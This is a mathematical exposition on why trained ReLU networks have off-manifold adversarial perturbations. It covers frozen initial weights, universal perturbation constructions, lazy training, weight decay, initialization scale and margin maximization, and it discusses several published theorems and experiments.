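For the projected data, the linear model needed 18%. The network's slope is smaller by a factor of √(k/m) because half of the neurons output zero. On raw MNIST, neither model has a small adversarial perturbation that lies only in the exactly untrained directions.

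The theorem takes k as given. About half of the neurons are active on a typical input at initialization, but training can change that fraction. If only 2% were active on an image, the typical slope in the first row would fall from 0.69 to 0.14. The probability applies to a single image chosen without knowledge of the orthogonal components. This includes any training or test image, but not an image that an attacker picks after inspecting those components.

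### A perturbation that works for every image

A steep slope at x does not prove that an adversarial example exists nearby. As z grows, active neurons can switch off and inactive ones can switch on, and the output may level out before it reaches zero. Theorem 5.1 avoids this problem by using a direction other than the gradient. For an image that the network puts in class +1, the perturbation is

z = α × (sum of wᵢ⊥ over neurons with uᵢ < 0, minus sum of wᵢ⊥ over neurons with uᵢ > 0)

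where α is a positive number that sets the length. For an image in class −1, the sign is reversed.

The sum includes every neuron, active or not, so the direction is the same for all images in P, which makes it a universal perturbation up to the choice of sign. The direction does not depend on the labels or on training, which affects only how far an attacker must move along it. The subspace, the initial weights and the signs of the output weights are all set before training starts, so someone who knew P and the random seed could compute the direction in advance.

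Steepest descent would follow −g_⊥, which includes terms only from the active neurons. A step along −g_⊥ changes an inactive neuron's input by a dot product between random vectors, which is as likely to be positive as negative. An inactive neuron with a positive output weight might then switch on and raise the output that the attacker is trying to lower. The universal direction includes −wᵢ⊥ for each such neuron, which pushes its input further below zero.

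However, the universal direction is less steep than the direction of steepest descent perpendicular to P. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is about √(k/m), so they are about 45 degrees apart when half of the neurons are active.

For example, suppose a network has two neurons with output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, and that d = 784 and ℓ = 752. Suppose also that an image of class +1 gives the neurons inputs of 3 and 0.5, so the output is 2.5/√2, or about 1.77. The orthogonal components w₁⊥ and w₂⊥ each have length about 0.98 and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so adding z = α(w₂⊥ − w₁⊥) to the image lowers the first input by about 0.96α and raises the second by the same amount. At α = 1.3, both inputs equal 1.75 and the output is zero. The perturbation is about 1.8 long, or 6% of the image's length.

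### The proof of Theorem 5.1

The proof follows the same idea with m neurons. We can take the image to be in class +1. The perturbation changes the input of neuron i by wᵢ⊥ · z, which has two parts:

- The neuron's own component contributes α‖wᵢ⊥‖², or about αℓ/d. This part is positive for neurons with a negative output weight and negative for the others, as the attacker wants.
- The dot products with the other m − 1 components contribute a random amount of either sign, typically around α√(ℓ(m − 1))/d.

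The first part is larger than the second by a factor of about √(ℓ/(m − 1)). To make it win in every neuron at once, Melamed and colleagues assume that

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

with the natural logarithm. Under this condition, with high probability, the first part is at least αℓ/(2d) in every neuron and the second is at most half of that. So the input of every neuron with a negative output weight rises by at least C = αℓ/(4d), and the input of every neuron with a positive output weight falls.

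The neurons with positive output weights now contribute less to the output than before, or at most the same. The proof ignores this gain. It also ignores any neurons with negative output weights that switch on along the way. It counts only those that were active on x from the start, and from here on k stands for the number of these neurons alone. Each of them lowers the output by at least C/√m, so

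N(x + z) ≤ N(x) − kC/√m

Choosing α = 8√m · d · |N(x)| / (ℓk) makes the reduction at least 2N(x). The output ends at −N(x) or below, which is well past the boundary. (The paper has N(x) without the absolute value, which has to be added for images in class −1.)

Finally, the sum of m independent orthogonal components has length at most √(2mℓ/d) with high probability. Multiplying by α gives the bound on the size of the perturbation:

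‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k) · √(d/ℓ)

The total probability of success is at least 1 − 5(m e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d). The random events in the proof concern only the orthogonal components and the output signs, so when they hold, they hold for all images in P simultaneously, including one an attacker chose after inspecting the network. Theorem 5.1 is stronger than Theorem 4.1 in this respect.

### What the theorem covers at realistic sizes

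The condition on ℓ is very demanding. Since ℓ can't exceed d, it limits the width of the network:

| Width m | Required ℓ for MNIST (d = 784) | Required ℓ for 224 × 224 colour photographs (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 426 |
| 3 | 567 | 904 |
| 4 | 906 | 1,411 |
| 100 | about 50,000 | about 67,000 |
| 1,000 | about 655,000 | about 823,000 |

With d = 784, a network can have at most three neurons. For raw MNIST, where ℓ is at most 140, the limit is below two. If half of the directions in the colour photographs were orthogonal to the data, the limit would be 111 neurons.

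The bound on the perturbation is also large. Suppose half the neurons have an output weight of the opposing sign and half of those are active, so a quarter of all neurons are usable. For ℓ = 752 and d = 784, the bound is then 8√2 × 4 × 1.02, or about 46, times |N(x)|. Even an output of 1, a predicted probability of only 73%, gives a bound well above the image's length of 28. A network with three neurons can't have exactly a quarter of them usable, but the bound for the same output is still large, at 35 with one usable neuron and 17 with two. The guaranteed probability of success is 1 − 5/√784, or about 82%.

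Theorem 5.1 therefore does not guarantee a small perturbation for any network that someone would train on MNIST. The result is asymptotic. If ℓ and k stay at fixed fractions of d and m while d grows, the bound on ‖z‖ is a constant times |N(x)|, while the image's length grows like √d, so the ratio of the bound to the image's length shrinks, but slowly. With a quarter of the neurons usable and nearly all directions orthogonal, the bound for an output of 5 falls below 10% of the image's length only when d exceeds about five million, the number of values in a colour photograph with 1,300 pixels a side.

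Much of this weakness comes from the proof. In the two-neuron example, a perturbation of length 1.8 reached the boundary, while the theorem's bound is 41. If the second neuron's input had started at −0.5 instead of 0.5, k would be zero and the theorem would not apply. But the neuron would soon switch on, and a perturbation of length about 2.5 in the same direction would reach the boundary.

Melamed and colleagues call the condition on ℓ a technical limitation of their method, and a simple estimate supports this. The proof controls the accidental dot products in each neuron separately, and in a wide network they are much larger than the useful part. But they have random signs, so they largely cancel when the output sums over all the neurons, while the useful parts add up. The initial slope along the universal direction is about (k/m)√(ℓ/d) at any width, where k again counts all active neurons.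 For ℓ = 752 and half of the neurons active, the slope is 0.49. If it stayed constant, a perturbation of length about 10, or 36% of the image's length, would bring an output of 5 to zero. A constant slope isn't guaranteed in a wide trained network, because many neurons may switch on or off along the way.

### How large the output gets

Both theorems make the perturbation proportional to |N(x)|, so they need some limit on the output. Melamed and colleagues estimate one from the loss. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to q = yN(x) is

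−e^(−q) / (1 + e^(−q))

The paper's text mistakenly includes an extra factor of q in the numerator, but this does not affect the conclusion. At q = log²(d), the derivative is smaller in magnitude than e^(−log²(d)) = d^(−log d), which shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d. Once every training example has an output this large, polynomially many further steps in d change practically nothing. The margin, the smallest value of yN(x) over the training set, therefore stops growing at around log²(d), which is polylogarithmic in d, meaning bounded by a power of log d.

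An input on the margin thus has an output of order log²(d) at most, while its length is around √d. For large d, the perturbation is much shorter than the input. For d = 784, however, log²(d) is about 44 and √d is 28, so the estimate doesn't show that the perturbation is shorter. √d overtakes log²(d) only at d ≈ 5,500. In practice, training slows down long before the output reaches 44, because the loss's derivative is already below one millionth at an output of 14.

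The estimate applies only to training examples on the margin. There is always at least one, and Melamed and colleagues cite earlier experiments on random points from a sphere in which more than 90% of the inputs were on the margin. Other images in P can have larger outputs, and the theorem's perturbation grows in proportion to the output.

### Frozen weights, but not a frozen function

It is tempting to summarize the argument by saying that initialization fixes a network's behaviour off the manifold. That is true of a linear model, but for a ReLU network it is true only of the orthogonal weights. Let aᵢ = wᵢ · x be the input of neuron i on an unperturbed image x in P. Then

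N(x + z) = u₁σ(a₁ + w₁⊥ · z) + … + uₘσ(aₘ + wₘ⊥ · z)

Training sets the numbers aᵢ, which determine which neurons respond to z at first and how far z has to go before others switch. Off-manifold behaviour therefore depends on both the random vectors wᵢ⊥, which come from initialization, and how training combines them.

The orthogonal gradient therefore differs from image to image. The cosine between the gradients at two images is roughly the number of neurons active on both, divided by the average number active per image. If each image activates half of the neurons and a quarter of all neurons are active on both, the cosine is about 0.5. If training leads images of the same class to activate mostly the same neurons, their gradients become nearly parallel. Two networks that start from the same seed but learn different labels can also have different orthogonal gradients at the same image, even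 though their orthogonal weights are identical.

In practice, training also changes the output weights. The gradient for uᵢ contains the neuron's output on the training images, which doesn't depend on wᵢ⊥, so the independence argument still holds. The typical length of the orthogonal gradient becomes √(ℓ/d) times the square root of the sum of uᵢ² over the active neurons. If training doubles those output weights, it doubles the orthogonal gradient without changing the orthogonal weights. Training can also reverse the sign of an output weight, so we can no longer predict the universal direction from the seed before training.

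Finding different off-manifold behaviour before and after training therefore doesn't refute the explanation. Setting every wᵢ⊥ to zero in the trained network is a more direct test. If the data lie exactly in P, this leaves every output on P unchanged and removes all sensitivity to perturbations perpendicular to P. Any remaining adversarial perturbation must have a component inside P that changes the prediction by itself.

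### Theorems about fully random networks

Melamed and colleagues built on results about untrained networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a random ReLU network whose layers narrow quickly, a typical d-dimensional input x has an adversarial perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. That is about 1 for an input of length 28 in 784 dimensions. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed this requirement for two-layer networks, using the same scale of weights that Melamed and colleagues later used.

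Their proof uses three facts about an input of length √d: the output is around 1 in size, the gradient has length around 1, and the gradient hardly changes within any distance much shorter than √d. Over such distances the network is almost linear, so one step of constant length along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. They also remark that for ReLU networks the step could instead follow the sum of all the weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight. This is the direction in Theorem 5.1, with the full weight vectors in place of their orthogonal components.

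Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the near-linearity argument to any fixed number of layers. But they also found that if the depth grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, dropped the upper limit on width and allowed many activation functions besides the ReLU.

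The most recent results concern convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) starts from the fact that the distribution of a random network doesn't change when the inputs are rotated. If both classes take up a substantial share of the possible rotations of an input, almost every rotation is close to the boundary between them. This geometric argument shows that a perturbation exists but gives no way to find it. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that, for smooth activation functions, a single gradient step finds one.

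| Result | Network | Condition on width | How to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Random ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Random ReLU, two layers | Above about d log²(d), below e^(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Random ReLU, fixed depth | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
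| Montanari and Wu | Random, general activation, fixed depth | None, as long as it grows | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Random convolutional ReLU, fixed depth | Enough channels, no upper limit | No method given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Random convolutional, smooth activation, fixed depth | Must not increase much between layers | One gradient step |
| Melamed and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | Two-layer ReLU with trained first layer | At most about ℓ/(32 log(m²d)) | Formula using the initial weights |

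Both convolutional results for these activations also require the number of channels (values stored at each position) to exceed the logarithm of the number of positions by some factor. A colour photograph has three channels and tens of thousands of positions, so its raw pixels don't meet this condition.

These theorems about random networks all describe networks before training, when the prediction is arbitrary. At initialization, a two-layer ReLU network has a typical output of about 0.7 and a gradient of about the same length, so a perturbation of length 1 is enough to change the prediction. After training, the orthogonal slope is still about 0.7 if half of the neurons are active and ℓ is close to d, but the output may be 5 or 10. Haldar and colleagues argue from this growing gap between output and slope that the initial weights stop mattering.

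The proofs for random and trained networks nevertheless share their main step. To analyse the gradient at x, Bubeck and colleagues, like Montanari and Wu, split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The part along x determines which neurons are active, and the perpendicular part stays random and independent of this activation pattern. Melamed and colleagues make the same split using the whole subspace P instead of the line through x. This leaves fewer random directions, ℓ instead of d − 1, but gradient descent does not change the weights' components in any of them.

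This suggests a way to remove the width condition from Theorem 5.1. For a fixed image x, the network is a random two-layer network in the variable z, with the numbers aᵢ as biases. Perhaps one could show that it is nearly linear in z, as Bubeck and colleagues did without biases. But training links aᵢ to the sign of uᵢ, for instance by making neurons with positive output weights more active on images of class +1. The proofs for random networks use the absence of such a link to cancel terms. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and neither of the later convolutional papers addresses trained weights.

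Experiments on trained networks don't settle which mechanism produces adversarial examples. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 2 to 8 layers and 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with the images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image. That distance is close to the scale in their theorem, but the attack could move in any direction, so the perturbations may have depended on learned weights as much as random ones.

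Learned weights alone can make a network vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), the training data form clusters, and the adversarial perturbation is a weighted combination of the cluster centres, with opposite signs for the two classes. Its length relative to the inputs shrinks as the square root of the number of clusters grows, and it would be the same for every random seed. Melamed and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, in which the training points are nearly perpendicular and training itself, continued indefinitely, leads to a network with small adversarial perturbations.

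## Initialization scale and weight decay

Starting from smaller weights or shrinking the weights during training can reduce the orthogonal slope of a trained two-layer network. Melamed and colleagues prove a bound for each method.

### Starting from smaller weights

Suppose the initial weights have a general standard deviation β instead of 1/√d. The calculation behind the lower bound on the orthogonal gradient carries over with β² in place of 1/d, so the squared length of g_⊥ averages kℓβ²/m. It exceeds twice this average with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16), which gives Theorem 6.1:

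‖g_⊥‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The lower bound scales with β in the same way.

Since k is at most m and ℓ is at most d, the right-hand side is at most β√(2d). Corollary 6.1 sets β = 1/(d√2), which makes this bound 1/√d. At that slope, changing the output by a constant amount takes a perturbation of order √d, the same order as the input's length. For d = 784, this β is about 0.0009, about 40 times smaller than the standard 0.036.

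Even a much smaller reduction in β would help. For MNIST on 32 principal components with half of the neurons active, the standard scale gives a slope of 0.69, and a perturbation 26% as long as the image brings an output of 5 to zero. The slope is proportional to β, so dividing β by four makes the required perturbation about as long as the image.

These figures assume a constant slope, but the perturbation can switch on neurons that were inactive at x. A coarser estimate covers this case. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so a perturbation z perpendicular to P changes N by at most

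(|w₁⊥ · z| + … + |wₘ⊥ · z|) / √m

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is no more than the length of the vector with entries wᵢ⊥ · z. For normal random weights, that length is at most about β(√m + √ℓ)‖z‖ for every z. With m = 1,000, ℓ = 752 and the β of Corollary 6.1, the coefficient of ‖z‖ is 0.053. An attacker who stays perpendicular to P then needs a perturbation of length at least 94 to bring an output of 5 to zero, which is more than three times the length of the image. The estimate weakens as the network gets wider.

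Starting every wᵢ at zero does not work in a ReLU network, because neurons with the same output weight then receive the same gradient and remain identical. Under the common convention that the ReLU has slope 0 at 0, they receive no gradient at all. If the span of the data is known, one can instead project the random starting weights onto it. This sets every wᵢ⊥ to zero without changing training on P.

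### Shrinking the weights during training

Weight decay adds ½λ times the sum of the squared first-layer weights to the loss. The gradient of this penalty for neuron i is λwᵢ, and it is the only part of the update with a component perpendicular to P. A step of size η therefore changes the orthogonal weights to

wᵢ⊥ − ηλwᵢ⊥ = (1 − ηλ)wᵢ⊥

After T steps, every orthogonal component has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)^T and kept its direction. Repeating the calculation behind Theorem 6.1 with β = (1 − ηλ)^T/√d gives Theorem 6.2:

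‖g_⊥‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)^T √(2kℓ/(md))

Melamed and colleagues infer that weight decay is equivalent to starting from smaller weights and training without decay. This is true for the component of the weights orthogonal to P, which is enough for the theorem. Inside P, however, the penalty works against the gradient of the data loss throughout training and can change what the network learns there.

Corollary 6.2 reaches the earlier bound of 1/√d once (1 − ηλ)^T has fallen to 1/√(2d). For d = 784, this means shrinking the orthogonal weights by a factor of 39.6. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, each step removes 0.005% of these weights, so this takes about 74,000 steps (ln(39.6)/0.00005). On 60,000 training images in minibatches of 128, that is 157 passes through the data. The table gives intermediate stages for MNIST on 32 components, with half the neurons active and a constant slope.

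| Remaining share of the orthogonal weights | Steps | Typical slope | Length for an output of 5, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 1/2 | 13,900 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 1/4 | 27,700 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| 1/10 | 46,100 | 0.069 | 2.6 |
| 1/39.6 | 73,600 | 0.017 | 10 |

The number of steps depends only weakly on the input dimension. Colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels have 192 times as many input values as MNIST images, but shrinking the orthogonal weights by the corollary's factor takes only 1.7 times as many steps, about 126,000. The training schedule matters more. If the step size drops tenfold halfway through, the orthogonal weights shrink ten times more slowly from then on. Momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 makes the effective step size roughly ten times larger if the penalty's gradient is included in the running sum, so 74,000 steps become about 7,400. Adam requires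 a separate calculation.

If training with weight decay converges, the orthogonal component vanishes. At convergence, λwᵢ balances the gradient from the data, which is a weighted sum of training inputs, so each wᵢ must lie in their span. How much of the orthogonal component remains under weight decay therefore depends on how long training ran compared with 1/(ηλ) steps.

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, had already worked out this effect for the same kind of linear teacher and student that Advani and Saxe used. With decay, the part of the student's initial weights perpendicular to the training inputs shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is the training time. For small steps, this is the factor in Theorem 6.2, with t corresponding to ηT.

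Krogh and Hertz studied ordinary test error with too few examples, not adversarial perturbations. They showed that an arbitrarily small weight decay eventually selects the minimum-norm solution, which is also the best one on average. With noisy labels, the best decay strength λ depends on the noise, but any positive λ eventually removes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training examples. This is guaranteed only in the limit of long training, and halving λ doubles the training time needed.

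For nonlinear networks, they could only make the argument locally, because the weights that fit the examples form a curved surface. They also trained a network of about 8,400 weights to pronounce English words. Its error on words outside the training set was clearly lower with weight decay (λ = 0.00008) than without it.

### Toy datasets and projected MNIST

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on small datasets that can be plotted. In one, a two-layer network with 100 neurons learns to classify seven points spaced evenly along the diagonal from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Both layers are trained, unlike in the theorems. One run starts all weights at a third of their default size, and another keeps the default size but adds weight decay of 0.005. Every run stops at a margin of 0.3, so differences in distance to the boundary don't simply reflect differences in margin. With the default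 initialization and no decay, the decision boundary passes close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line, and either remedy moves it much further away.

The second dataset is a grid of 25 points on a plane in three dimensions. The main version shows the same effect in a weaker form, which Melamed and colleagues chose because it is easier to draw. According to the paper's appendix, this grid lies at height 0.5, so the plane misses the origin. Training therefore changes the weights perpendicular to the plane along with the biases, as it does when a pixel is white in every image. The appendix also has a cleaner version, with the grid at height zero and the default starting scale, in which both remedies produce boundaries almost perpendicular to the plane.

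In a larger experiment, Melamed and colleagues measured distances in 784 dimensions. They trained three-layer networks, dividing only the first layer's initial weights by a range of factors. One dataset consisted of random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other of MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. For 200 random points from each dataset, they ran projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient with respect to the input and then projects back onto the permitted set of perturbations. They ran the attack within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restricting its direction.

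Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to the perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but made almost no difference to the attack within the data subspace P. We would expect this pattern if the frozen weights cause the off-manifold vulnerability, since training largely determines the weights inside P. The unrestricted result is the most informative because it implies that, at the standard scale, the shortest route to the boundary relied heavily on perpendicular directions. However, shrinking β can lengthen that route only up to the distance to the boundary within P, because the unrestricted attacker can always stay inside P.

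The MNIST result depends on the projection, because raw MNIST has too few exactly empty directions for their frozen weights alone to allow a small perturbation. Haldar and colleagues found that initialization made little difference, in contrast to this experiment.

### The output weights count too

The bounds contain β but not the size of the output weights, because Melamed and colleagues fix that at 1/√m. Replacing 1/√m with 1/m changes the upper bound from β√(2kℓ/m) to

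β√(2kℓ)/m

which is smaller by a factor of √m. For a network with 1,000 neurons, the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.022 without any change to β. A statement that some β is "small" therefore means little without the output scale. Multiplying β by a constant and dividing every output weight by it gives exactly the same function at the start.

The network in the main 25-point experiment has 4,000 neurons. Its output weights start at ±1, which makes the initial orthogonal slope 63 times steeper than it would be with ±1/√m.

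The two conventions also differ in how far the weights have to move. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons, inputs of length 28 and the standard β = 1/28, so that each neuron starts with an input of around 1. If 500 neurons are active on an image and training has to raise the output by 5, output weights of ±1/√m require each active neuron's input to shift by only 0.32 in the helpful direction. Few neurons switch on or off, and the network behaves almost like a linear model in its weights. With output weights of ±1/m, each input has to shift by 10, many times its starting value, so training determines which images a neuron responds to.

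The first case is lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values in every direction. The second is feature learning. A smaller β also favours feature learning. At the β of Corollary 6.1, a neuron's input starts at about 0.025, so a shift of 0.32 is about 13 times its starting value. Shrinking the initial weights can therefore remove an unwanted component and also change the function that the network learns on the data, for better or worse.

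Small weights can also delay learning, depending on which layers train. In the network of the theorems, the output weights are fixed and the first layer's gradient contains uᵢ but not the size of wᵢ, so a small β doesn't slow the start. If both layers train and both start small, each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. The weights then grow exponentially from a tiny value, and dividing the starting scale by ten adds a fixed delay. With three layers, each gradient contains the product of the other two layers' weights, and dividing the starting scale by ten makes the delay about ten times longer. In the seven-point experiment, Melamed and colleagues used twice the step size for the run with small initial weights. They don't give a reason, but the larger step would offset some of the delay.

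### Adversarial examples in the lazy regime

If lazy training keeps all weights near their random start, theorems about random networks should nearly apply to the trained network. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) proves that they do for two-layer ReLU networks, and credits Chizat, Oyallon and Bach with tracing lazy training to a choice of scale.

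Their inputs have length 1 and their weights have β = 1, which gives the same outputs as inputs of length √d with β = 1/√d. A network is in the lazy regime if no weight vector has moved more than C/√m from its starting point, for some constant C. With C = 10 and m = 1,000, that distance is 0.32. For MNIST-sized inputs, the weight vectors start with length 28, so they can move by at most about 1% of their length.

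The proof shows that movements of this size preserve the properties of random networks that Bubeck and colleagues relied on. The input to each of the m neurons changes by at most C/√m, and each neuron has an output weight of ±1/√m, so the network's output changes by at most C. The gradient with respect to the network's input stays at least √d/4 long, because only around √m neurons can have switched on or off since initialization, too few to cancel the random sum. The gradient also stays nearly constant over the attacker's short step.

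A single step along the gradient, around 1/√d times as long as the input, is then enough to flip the prediction. For a given input, this holds with high probability for all networks in the lazy regime at once, so the training algorithm doesn't matter. Even adversarial training cannot produce a robust network without leaving the regime. Wang and colleagues deduce that at least 90% of test inputs on the unit sphere have an adversarial perturbation of this length, up to logarithmic factors.

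The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), up to constants. If those constants were 1, the lower limit would exceed the upper one for any realistic d below about three million, so the theorem is not guaranteed to apply at the size of MNIST.

Their experiments on separating the digits 0 and 1 suggest that the scaling holds there anyway. They shrank the images to as few as 25 pixels and trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons, stopping any run that left the lazy regime. All networks had a test error below 1%. Relative to the input, the smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d. When they allowed the weights to move further, flipping a prediction took a larger perturbation.

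Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially, pulling the weights back to within a fixed distance of their initial values after each update. They then attacked full-size images with perturbations of 20% of the input's length. When the permitted distance exceeded about 25/√m, where m is the number of neurons, training could produce networks that withstood every attack. Below that threshold, accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero. For 1,000 neurons the threshold is 0.79, which is less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length.

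Even outside the lazy regime, plain gradient descent cannot shrink the frozen component, though adversarial training can. The two explanations also predict different perturbations. In a lazy network, the weights barely move even within the data subspace P, so the lazy explanation doesn't require low-dimensional data, and an adversarial perturbation may lie within P.

### Attacks confined to a subspace

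*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) brings the two settings closer together. It studies an attacker who may only move within a subspace V of the input space. The work was motivated by attacks that query a model without access to its weights. One of these fools an image classifier more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 input values.

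The key quantity is the alignment α, the share of the gradient's length that lies in V. In a linear model, confining the attacker to V makes the required perturbation longer by a factor of 1/α. For nonlinear models, Dohmatob and colleagues prove a similar bound if the gradient varies little around the input and α is large compared with that variation. They then insert the three estimates by Wang and colleagues. For a lazy two-layer network and inputs of length √d, the result is that a perturbation of constant length within V flips almost every prediction. (The paper's statement of the required length omits the division by the alignment, which its own general theorem calls for.)

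V can be the space perpendicular to P. The gradient of a lazy network is still almost random, so α is about √(ℓ/d), which is 0.98 for MNIST on 32 components and between 0.29 and 0.42 for raw MNIST. This suggests that off-manifold adversarial examples exist in wide lazy networks, which Theorem 5.1 excludes through its condition on ℓ. But in these networks, the weights inside P may hardly move. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet extend their theory to fully trained networks, but they did test their formula on a trained convolutional network that distinguishes 0s from 8s. Attacks in random subspaces succeeded at least as often as the formula predicted.

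### Bounds based on the norm of the initial weights

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, make a broader claim about the initial weights, without assuming low-dimensional data. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from the features of each node and its neighbours. Their theorem for ordinary networks concerns a perturbation of length ε and a network with several layers, trained for t epochs. The output changes by at most ε times a product with one factor per layer:

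2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W_*‖

Here W₀ is the layer's initial weight matrix and W_* is the matrix that training converges to. The bound grows with the size of the initial weights and the length of training, and Ennadir and colleagues conclude that both make a network more vulnerable.

An upper bound alone does not support that conclusion, because the output may move much less than the bound allows. After 300 epochs, the number they use on graphs, 2^t is about 10⁹⁰, so the bound excludes practically nothing. They point out that (1 + ηL)^t can replace 2^t, where L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. This is much smaller when the steps are small, but the growth still comes from adding up the worst case at every step. If the weights converge to W_*, their norm also converges and cannot keep growing. Theorem 6.1 is also an upper bound, but it comes with a lower bound of the same form.

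Ennadir and colleagues derive a second bound for losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. The factor for each layer is then

(1 − μ/L)^t ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W_*‖

and the influence of the initial weights fades with training instead of growing. Data in a proper subspace violate the assumption, because the loss is completely flat along the orthogonal weights. μ is then zero and the initial term never shrinks. W_* isn't independent of the start either: in the linear model it equals the minimum-norm solution plus the initial orthogonal component. Adding weight decay to a linear model with a convex loss restores a curvature of at least λ, and the initial term then fades in much the way that Krogh and Hertz described.

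The experiments are better evidence than the bounds. On two citation networks, Ennadir and colleagues let an attacker add or remove 10% to 40% of the links. Larger initial variance made the attacks more successful, by 5 to 15 percentage points at the higher attack budgets. Accuracy under attack first rose during training and later declined. For an ordinary network on MNIST, the best and worst of several initialization methods differed by around 60 points at one attack strength, although their accuracy on clean images was similar. The paper's abstract reports gaps of up to 50%.

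These results show that the choice of initialization can affect robustness, but not that frozen weights are the reason. Changing a graph's links differs from moving an input perpendicular to a data subspace. Some of the graph plots also compare only large initial weights, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.9, whereas the 1/√d rule would give 0.026 for one of the datasets, which has 1,433 features per node. On MNIST, the attack could move the input in any direction, and different initializations can lead a network to learn different weights inside P. Separate attacks within P and perpendicular to it, as in the experiment by Melamed and colleagues, could distinguish the effect of these learned weights from that of the frozen ones.

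## Whether the initial component still matters after long training

A network's trained weights can keep growing while its frozen weights stay the same size. Haldar and colleagues base their objection on this difference, and attribute off-manifold vulnerability to weights that the network learns.

### Growing weights next to constant ones

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights reduces the logistic loss further, so no finite set of weights is optimal. The weights therefore grow without bound, but their direction can settle, which is called directional convergence.

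Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved which directions are possible limits. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all trained weights by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, with L equal to the number of trained layers. The theorem also requires the summed logistic loss to fall below log 2 at some point, which guarantees that every training example is on the correct side. From then on, the loss goes to zero, the length of θ (the list of all trained weights) goes to infinity, and any direction in which θ settles is that of a KKT point of the problem

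minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yⱼN(xⱼ) ≥ 1 for every training example j

The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 with the right sign. A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it need not be the best solution, even locally. For the first layer of a two-layer network, the conditions say

wᵢ = uᵢ × (sum of λⱼyⱼxⱼ over the training examples on which neuron i is active)

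where the numbers λⱼ are zero or positive, and positive only for examples exactly on the margin. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to P.

Haldar and colleagues describe this as the orthogonal weights converging to zero. But without weight decay, the orthogonal weights keep their initial values, and only their share of the total length goes to zero. The sign of a homogeneous network's output depends only on the direction of θ, so these weights still lose their influence on the prediction at any fixed distance from the data.

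Lyu and Li's proof for ReLU networks covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result for ordinary gradient descent needs a smooth activation function. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the gradient-flow result to steepest descent in other norms, where the limit of training minimizes a different norm of the weights.

### How slowly the frozen weights lose influence

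The two-point example from the beginning shows how long this takes. The training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with opposite labels, and the linear model starts at (0.2, 0.8). The average loss is log(1 + e^(−w₁)), so under gradient flow the first weight follows

dw₁/dt = 1/(1 + e^(w₁))

The solution satisfies w₁ + e^(w₁) = t + constant, so w₁ is close to log t for large t. The second weight stays at 0.8, and the vertical distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is w₁/0.8. Since log(t²) = 2 log t, doubling this distance requires squaring the training time. The boundary shift in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues fades at the same logarithmic rate.

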